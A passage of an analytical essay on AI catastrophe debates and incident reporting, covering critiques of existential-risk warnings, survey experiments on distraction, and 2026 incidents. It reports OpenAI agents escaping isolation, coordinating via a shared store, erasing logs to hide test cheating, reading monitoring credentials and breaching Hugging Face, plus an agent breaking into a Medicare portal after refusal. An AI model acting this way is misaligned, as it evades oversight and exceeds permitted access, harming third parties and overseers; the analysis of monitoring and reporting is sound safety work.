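Timnit Gebru rejects the same warnings, but she wants more regulation. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* recounts that she left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 more than 2,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. DAIR (2023) replied three days later that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening. DAIR said that companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, that synthetic media was spreading everywhere, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. It wanted people such as gig workers, artists and the traumatised staff who filter AI output to have a say.

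DAIR's reply argues that if newspapers describe an AI as a powerful mind that might turn on us, readers start to blame the AI and overlook the company that built and sold it. DAIR therefore wants the law to hold builders responsible for what their products do and to make them disclose their training data. The argument about blame holds even if AI is as dangerous as the letter's signatories feared, since somebody chose to build it.

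Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only if people are first careless, unwise or malicious, so we should work on those failings and need not devote many resources to takeover scenarios. They reply that if "frailty" means ordinary recklessness, some disasters could happen without it, for example when separate research groups each do something sensible and the combination turns out to be dangerous. If it covers every mistake anyone could make, they say, the argument only tells us to avoid mistakes, and we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which mistakes matter.

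The science journal Nature gave two further reasons in a 2023 editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to have it, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

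Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is close to what the editors feared. But he used it while calling the danger a hoax, so believing that AI is powerful seems to be enough to encourage a race, even when the believer thinks AI is harmless.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also studied the origins of talk about AI catastrophe. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their paper. TESCREAL is an acronym for several movements, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is among our most important duties). They argue that the wish to build artificial general intelligence grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, and that people in these movements use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. This may explain why the idea of catastrophe attracts certain people in California, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

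Gebru held to her view after the incidents of summer 2026. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that AI company heads market their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby for self-regulation. She calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

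Other critics question whom the news treats as an expert. The September alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that commentators hardly examined where such claims came from. In the article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how the news "constructed" expertise, saying that journalists believed insiders and either ignored critics or labelled them sceptics.

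She has a point about the numbers. People who work at AI companies learn a lot about how current models behave, but nobody has experience of how often superintelligence leads to extinction. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such percentages guesswork, though its author thinks it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

### Development and access first

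*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy parties in the global North frame AI as an existential risk, they increase investment in the digital economy at the expense of people who already suffer from colonial injustices. It says these parties try to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Misinformation campaigns in Kenya, for example, were doing damage before large language models existed. The article does not dismiss existential risk entirely, but it questions whether it should come first. It also finds that Western lists of immediate harms fit the global South badly.

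A government in a poorer country can use this to make a strong case for development. It has few AI specialists, and it may need them in clinics, schools and farming more than in research on rogue superintelligence. A slowdown agreed among countries that already have frontier systems could also leave it permanently behind. But access and safety are hard to separate. If an American or Chinese system escaped, a country without its own frontier developer would face the consequences and have nobody it could order to stop.

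Some politicians in rich countries rank the risks similarly. The same article describes a report in which a committee of the British House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Yet the committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe, and that dangerous capabilities might spread rapidly and uncontrollably without any early-warning indicators. It seems odd to give a danger low priority partly because it is unlikely, while admitting that there may be no warning when it becomes likely.

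### Three claims in one

The distraction claim can mean that warnings draw attention away from present harms, that they serve the interests of the people who issue them, or that they are false. Critics often move from one meaning to another without noticing. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the Nature editorial, quotes the editorial's conclusion, where the editors contrast narratives about existential risks with serious discussion of "actual risks". Calling the other risks "actual" implies that the warnings are false, but the editors' two reasons concerned only investment and who gets to speak.

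Suppose a company that sells flood barriers warns a town that its river is about to burst its banks. The council talks about the river for so long that it forgets to mend the school roof, and the company sells a lot of barriers. The river may still flood, even though the warning drew attention away from a present harm and made the company money.

The company's motive does matter if its word was the only reason to expect a flood. In that case, the councillors should return to what they believed before the warning. They still have no new evidence that the river is safe, and would have to measure it to find out more. With AI, the measurements are tests and incidents, some of which do not depend only on a company's word. OpenAI brought in independent researchers to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and their report described a "swarm" of about 1,200 agents that had coordinated it, according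 to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but it is evidence about AI systems, and it remains evidence even if Anthropic's motives are suspect.

The crowding-out claim also depends on a view about how likely the danger is, because attention to a danger is a distraction only if the danger gets more attention than it deserves. If the danger is real, it can be right to put off other problems for a while to deal with it.

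Some critics keep the three meanings separate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they want governments to concentrate on accountability because they think talk of superintelligence weakens the analysis behind AI policy. Someone could agree with them and still want a plan for a model that escapes.

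### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the crowding-out claim from editorials, blog posts and news reports. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future
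- it leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet

A second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but according to one paper, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually downplayed the risks.

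There is little sign that companies are using future risks to distract from present harms either. Google's head publicly called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that restrictive agreements prevented employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to draw attention to those risks would be unlikely to restrict such reports. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

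They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", and that attention to one kind of risk can increase attention to others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning training data, while someone worried about takeover may think this doesn't help.

The paper's evidence for that verdict is rather thin. A handful of laws on deepfakes cannot show how many more would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The example of Newsom's veto is also out of date, because California has since adopted Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. As in the flood barriers example, this is a reason to check the evidence rather than ignore it.

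The main experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

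They divided the participants in each study into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

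The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
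| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or barely changed, whereas distraction should have lowered them. In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

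One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, so it may well have been chance. But only the second study included British participants, so the third could not show whether the drop came from them. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction.

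The experiments also measured worry, which people don't have to divide between risks. A participant can rate her concern about deepfakes and extinction at nine out of ten each. But a legislature has a fixed number of days, and a foundation that gives a grant to one group of researchers cannot give the same money to another. Critics such as Gebru are mostly talking about limited resources like these. Five headlines in a single survey also cannot reproduce the effect of months of coverage, and in 2024 nobody could have read about a real break-in by a swarm of AI agents.

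The results are even less informative about China. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, where people were already worried about immediate harms and newspapers could report them freely. In China, censorship and the lack of independent organisations limit attention to immediate harms whether or not anyone mentions extinction.

Later research has not filled these gaps. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not establish what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A 2023 analysis by Grunewald, cited by Swoboda and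 colleagues, comes closest to measuring wider attention. It found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding.

Events in the United States in September 2026 offer an informal test of the distraction claim. Extinction was widely covered in the news, but voters still objected to data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education, according to The Korea Times. Big Technology describes politicians using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, which many voters already disliked for other reasons. In this case, fear of catastrophe seems to have helped an existing complaint. A more rigorous test would be to count hearings, bills and grants on discrimination or deepfakes before and after that month.

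### Who gains from the warnings

People who are suspicious of motives treat company heads, employees and academics as one group, although they stand to gain and lose different things. A company head might hope that frightening descriptions of a product will make it sound too powerful to do without, or that new rules will restrict competitors. Sacks suggested another motive when he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

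The warnings have also been expensive. Technology shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, because slower development could mean less demand for chips and data centres. Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 over safety concerns, and within weeks the company had paused the training of its most powerful models. According to Big Technology, the labs need rapid growth to justify their valuations, and if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are "a massive failure". This makes the simple version of "fear marketing" difficult to believe, though it doesn't prove that Altman is sincere, since a company can have several reasons for putting off a listing.

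Companies benefit more obviously from fear of China. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive global market. Johnson used the race with China to argue that Congress should leave safety to the companies. Anthropic has itself warned that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anyone who distrusts a warning because an AI company profits from it should distrust warnings about China at least as much. Gebru is consistent on this point, since Fakti.bg reports her objection that talk of geopolitical rivalry also draws attention away from discrimination and the power of large companies.

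Individual employees have less to gain from selling the product. Coxon accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to help either company attract customers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Resigning can also bring rewards. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI. Giving up a job is good evidence that someone believes what he says, but sincere people are often wrong about the future.

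Sacks's accusation is awkward for the president he advises. A company faces massive liability for a cyberattack only if its products could help cause one, so it has this selfish motive for slowing down only if part of the danger is real. Sacks also wrote to the company heads, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The next day, Trump said the government already had all the power it needed over these companies.

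## Whether the authorities would find out in time

Most governments do not see what AI companies see in their labs. David Sacks told the heads of AI companies that he didn't either, though he said it to question their motives. A government can order a shutdown only after it hears that something is wrong, and the first people able to notice usually work for the developer.

### The path of a warning

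A warning starts with a trace of the behaviour, such as a log entry, a burst of network traffic or the model's own reasoning. Sometimes there is no trace, because nobody turned the monitoring on or the model removed it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. The models wrote openly about these attempts in their chain of thought, the running notes a model makes as it works. A monitor that reads those notes can catch such a model, but only while models keep writing down what they are doing.

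Someone then has to recognise what the trace means. An engineer who sees odd traffic late at night may take it for a faulty script. If she does recognise it, she has to persuade a manager who has the authority to stop the work and may have a deadline to meet. The company then has to decide to tell the government, and its lawyers will probably want to establish the facts first. Inside the government, the message has to reach someone who can give an order.

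Even short delays can add up and make a warning too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took three days, from 11 to 13 July 2026, so a warning delayed by one day at each of these steps would have arrived after the attack was over.

### Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several new models for internal research. It intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these agents came to use a shared software store as a message board and found a way onto the internet.

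Staff saw parts of this well before the attack. The table follows the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident remained unaware of the board's importance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
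| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared store, which had crashed | Staff took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice, from the day before, of a security incident | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
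| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, almost eight weeks after an internal team first saw the message board. For the last of those weeks, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company, and when it made an enquiry on 17 July, it did so as a worried customer.

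The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff had found the right test and had seen agents using the message board to move through the network, but they let the test continue. This mistake is easier to understand because the test was meant to measure how well models could find and exploit software flaws, and an agent probing a network during such a test can look like it is doing its assigned task.

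OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that its staff used, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat generous, since OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

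OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would help with an alert that everyone recognises as severe, but on 27 June the staff on duty judged that theirs was not serious enough to stop anything. The company also had trouble finding everything it wanted to stop. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

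Outsiders have learned about the earliest missed warnings mainly from OpenAI. The company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full one could take weeks or months. Such an investigation could help prevent the next incident but would be too slow to stop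 one already under way.

No government ordered any of the stops OpenAI describes. The first official action Axios mentions is a subpoena that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI in late August.

### The Medicare portal

While searching for other misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found an earlier case. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test when a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It got into the system and opened non-public files, which included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'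 records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the warning almost hour by hour, in Australian time, through emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, another 29 days later and 83 days after the incident (the commonly quoted figure of 84 is based on the American date). OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports.

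OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, although it had a more direct route. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the company formally notified the government.

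The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and found it almost 36 hours later, the following afternoon. On 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed that the flaw was real, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard that day. The agency had not yet contacted the institute when one of the minister's staff asked about it. The adviser suggested telling the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

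The low rating was reasonable for a data breach, because the files contained little of value, but it did not take into account that an AI had opened them. When an AI breaks into a website to read health statistics after the site has refused it access, while doing a task for its developer, that is evidence about what the next, more capable AI might do. Services Australia's procedures were designed for break-ins by people, and they had weaknesses even there. In 2024 auditors found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

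The government was paying attention to AI. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber intelligence agency, published a note about the Hugging Face attack and the growing AI abilities it demonstrated. An agent from the same company had got into an Australian government website five weeks before the note, but the directorate did not hear about it until almost eight weeks after the note.

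### Whether state ownership would have helped

Government ownership of OpenAI could hardly have sped up the announcement in the Hugging Face case, because the company disclosed its involvement one day after it worked out what had happened. Nearly all the delay came earlier, while different members of staff knew different parts of what had happened. Managers didn't hear about the message board, and a minister would have been even further removed from it.

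The Medicare case is more favourable to state ownership. News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For at most the first 54 days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident, and a state owner would not have known about it either. OpenAI then kept what it knew to itself for at least 29 days, which a state owner could have forbidden. The last nine days were a delay within government. State ownership might therefore have shortened the wait by about a third, if the company's staff had reported to somebody who read their messages promptly.

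A government can also get most of this benefit without owning the developers. It could require them to monitor internal tests, pause after a serious alert and telephone a named official within a day. A state owner could impose the same rules, but ownership would not automatically put them in place. In both incidents, people needed monitoring that covered the right tests and a clear instruction about whom to tell.

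Whether the authorities find out in time also depends on the owner's motives. A private company may keep quiet about a problem that could hurt its share price or attract lawsuits. In a ministry that runs its own laboratory, officials may keep quiet to protect their careers and budgets, or because they have promised their superiors results.

### What Chinese regulators see

China's registration system misses much of what happens inside a company. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a Chinese company might not have to register a model like it.

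Registration also focuses on a model's answers. Under the national standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks such as discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and content that threatens state power. A model can answer all of them acceptably and still break out of a test environment to finish a difficult task. The law does not require tests for help with biological weapons, as NDTV noted, or with chemical weapons.

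The public learns even less. Concordia AI, a safety research group, found that only five of ten leading Chinese firms reported results from safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. Companies may run tests without publishing them, or show the results to officials in private, so the count is a poor measure of what the Chinese government knows. But unpublished results limit what anyone else can check. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment that belonged to the British government.

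China has stricter rules for reporting incidents. Under national measures in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. A nine-day delay in reporting, as with the Medicare portal, would break these rules if the incident counted as serious. But the measures define seriousness mainly by damage, such as the number of people affected or the money lost, so like the Australian rating, they could miss an AI that escapes without doing much damage.

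### Reporting laws in Europe, the United States and Australia

Western reporting laws allow more time, though some of them are aimed more directly at AI. The table compares the main deadlines.

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (code of practice) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
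| California (Senate Bill 53) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| Australia | Nothing specific to AI yet | None yet |

These deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to think that one has happened. If the European five-day limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. The New York limit would have required a report by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. The reports would also have gone to European or New York officials, who would still have had to tell the Australian government.

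Reporting laws can define incidents narrowly. In California, loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in either of the 2026 incidents, so neither met this definition. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company's lawyers could spend most of the fifteen days allowed for reporting arguing about whether these conditions were met.

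Duties to look for problems would have done more to cut the 54 days than a shorter deadline. California has made a start by requiring large developers to periodically send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives the state information from inside the company that Chinese registration does not. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, so someone who saw a message board in May and got no answer from a manager could report it elsewhere. Companies there must explain how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any. The European code expects independent evaluators to examine the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

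Australia is still deciding what to require. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October 2026 that they reported such incidents at their own discretion but would welcome a law, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a regulator that can impose heavy penalties, and expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

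According to HeadTopics, the Australian plans include some protection for companies that report promptly. This seems sensible. If a company faces the same penalty whether it reports an incident or someone else discovers it, and most incidents leave no victim who would notice, the company is better off saying nothing.

### Whether bad news reaches the top

One objection to the switch-off argument is that an authoritarian government that punishes people for bringing bad news will hear less of it, and may learn of a danger only when it is too large to hide. In the early weeks of Covid-19, for example, China's party-state was slow to acknowledge the danger, and then used the same powers that the switch-off argument relies on.

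On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS, the disease that had spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. Four days later the police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January. On 23 January they closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, but the mayor said about five million had already left. Similar restrictions soon followed across much of the country.

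China had tried to prevent this kind of delay. After SARS, it built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to the national disease control centre, so that local officials could not hold the reports back. But hospitals in Wuhan were used to asking permission, and they still deferred to local health officials. The mayor later told state television that he could release information only with authorisation from above.

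The four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents could fail in the same way. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who discovers that a model has escaped would have to report something embarrassing about a company the government regards as important. If the provincial government has invested in that company, the first official to hear about the escape may be embarrassed too. Censors also remove complaints about technology, including some that might otherwise alert more senior officials.

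However, the comparison with Covid is limited. News of the first patients had to reach Beijing through thousands of doctors and several layers of local government, whereas only a handful of companies build China's frontier systems, and they deal with national regulators regularly. Wuhan's officials also faced a disease that nobody had identified. The AI standards committee has already described models that break out of isolation, so an official who receives such a report in 2026 at least has a document that gives him reason to take it seriously. Still, reporting one's own accidents is harder than publishing warnings about other people's.

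Democracies also hide accidents. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a plant in northern England owned by the British state. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry, partly because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the public could not read it for about thirty years. One reason for the secrecy was therefore Britain's position in an international contest over technology, and a democratic government with its own AI laboratory could easily have the same reason.

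The head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Bot Mutiny reports that the government released its review's recommendations but withheld the findings. Yet a senator asked for the correspondence and got almost 100 pages of it, whereas nobody could force the release of similar messages from Wuhan. The Australian messages confirmed that the warning had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

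This kind of openness usually comes too late to help with the incident itself, but it can help people fix the procedure before the next one. Occasionally it helps sooner. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. When OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files four days later, it could compare them with that notice. If Hugging Face had needed official permission to publish, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

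### Officials inside the laboratory

A government that places its own officials inside a laboratory could learn more than it would through any of these laws. The officials could read alerts as they arrived, without waiting for the company's lawyers to approve a summary. They could also compare laboratories. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Each company had treated its incidents as its own problem. An official with access to all three companies might have noticed sooner that agents across the industry were getting into real systems during tests.

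China could probably place officials inside AI companies faster than the United States could, since its companies are used to following instructions from regulators. But an official in the building depends on what the monitors record and what the staff understand. At OpenAI in late June, an official would have received the same alert as the people on call, and might have accepted their explanation that it was only a test. She would be more useful if she knew enough to disagree with them and had the authority to stop the test.

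She would also need to have no stake in the project's success. If the state owns the laboratory and her superiors have promised the leadership a powerful model by a certain date, an escape is bad news for them too. In Wuhan, the officials who first heard about the disease were among those Beijing was most likely to blame for it.

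## Whether rulers would give the order, and who would obey

An official who recognises a dangerous AI in time still needs a superior who wants it stopped and people running the machines who will obey the order. A president may want to halt a training run but lack clear legal authority to do so. A party leader who can halt almost anything may prefer to wait.

### What China has made its technology companies do

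In November 2020 Chinese regulators made Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, call off what would have been the world's largest stock market listing, 48 hours before trading was to begin. Later that month they summoned 27 internet companies and lectured them on monopoly and unfair competition. Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* puts the lost market value at trillions of dollars. According to The Wire China, the ride-hailing company Didi faced $1.2 billion in fines and had to reverse its New York listing, and the government banned or froze whole industries, such as online tutoring.

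The companies adapted quickly, which is good evidence that they would obey an order about AI. But most of these orders concerned money, ownership and business practices. The closest to a shutdown came in July 2021, when the cyberspace regulator told app stores to remove Didi's app, though people who had already installed it could still book rides.

The crackdown also came late. Angela Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, a legal study of the campaign, traces the delay to how information moves through the Chinese state. The top leaders are powerful generalists who rely on specialised regulators for information. While the leaders are promoting innovation, regulators avoid anything that might hurt growth and report less bad news to them. The leaders therefore learn of a problem when it is close to a crisis, then mobilise the whole administration at once, with little restraint from the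 courts.

Beijing is promoting AI now much as it once promoted internet platforms, so regulators have the same reason to hold back. The leaders could wait years to regulate the platforms, but they may have much less time to respond to AI, since the attack on Hugging Face took three days.

### Manus and OpenClaw

Two cases from 2026 test Chinese authority over AI more directly. One involves Manus, a company that sells an AI agent. It began in Beijing, moved to Singapore, ended its services in China, and in December 2025 agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's top planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the company's website already described it as part of Meta. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing had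 never before used its review of foreign investment to undo a completed purchase.

Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law, but the two companies separated anyway. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* dates the completion of the split to 1 September. So Beijing had made an American company and a Singaporean one undo their deal, probably with the help of its travel ban on Manus executives. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report that the ban covered two of the founders.

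It took about four months, though, and the order was about who owned Manus. The agent stayed in service, with some interruptions, because Beijing wanted to keep the technology out of American hands, not to shut it down.

OpenClaw is a harder case because no company controls it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote the free program, which lets an AI agent read its user's messages, make bookings and run commands. By mid-March 2026 there were about 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Users complained of agents that deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

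State agencies, state-owned companies and the largest banks received notices about the program that month, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees could no longer install it at work or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only needed permission, and some had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it. Reuters could not verify these notices (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The public warnings are better documented. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions guidelines from the industry ministry's database of software flaws and a separate warning from the central bank.

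While the central government was warning people about OpenClaw, city governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering millions of yuan to start-ups that built on it. Steinberger said that employees at many Chinese companies might be fired for not using it. A manager in Shenzhen who wanted to follow government policy would have had trouble telling what it was. By May the central government had decided to encourage AI agents, with conditions, and three national bodies published guidance describing nineteen ways to use them.

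Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve AGI. He sees China as a hybrid, in which the state sets directions and supports the industry while companies compete fiercely to build the products. OpenClaw fits this description much better than it fits one of complete state command. Tencent and Alibaba each feared losing customers to the other, so they released their own versions within weeks without needing an order from Beijing.

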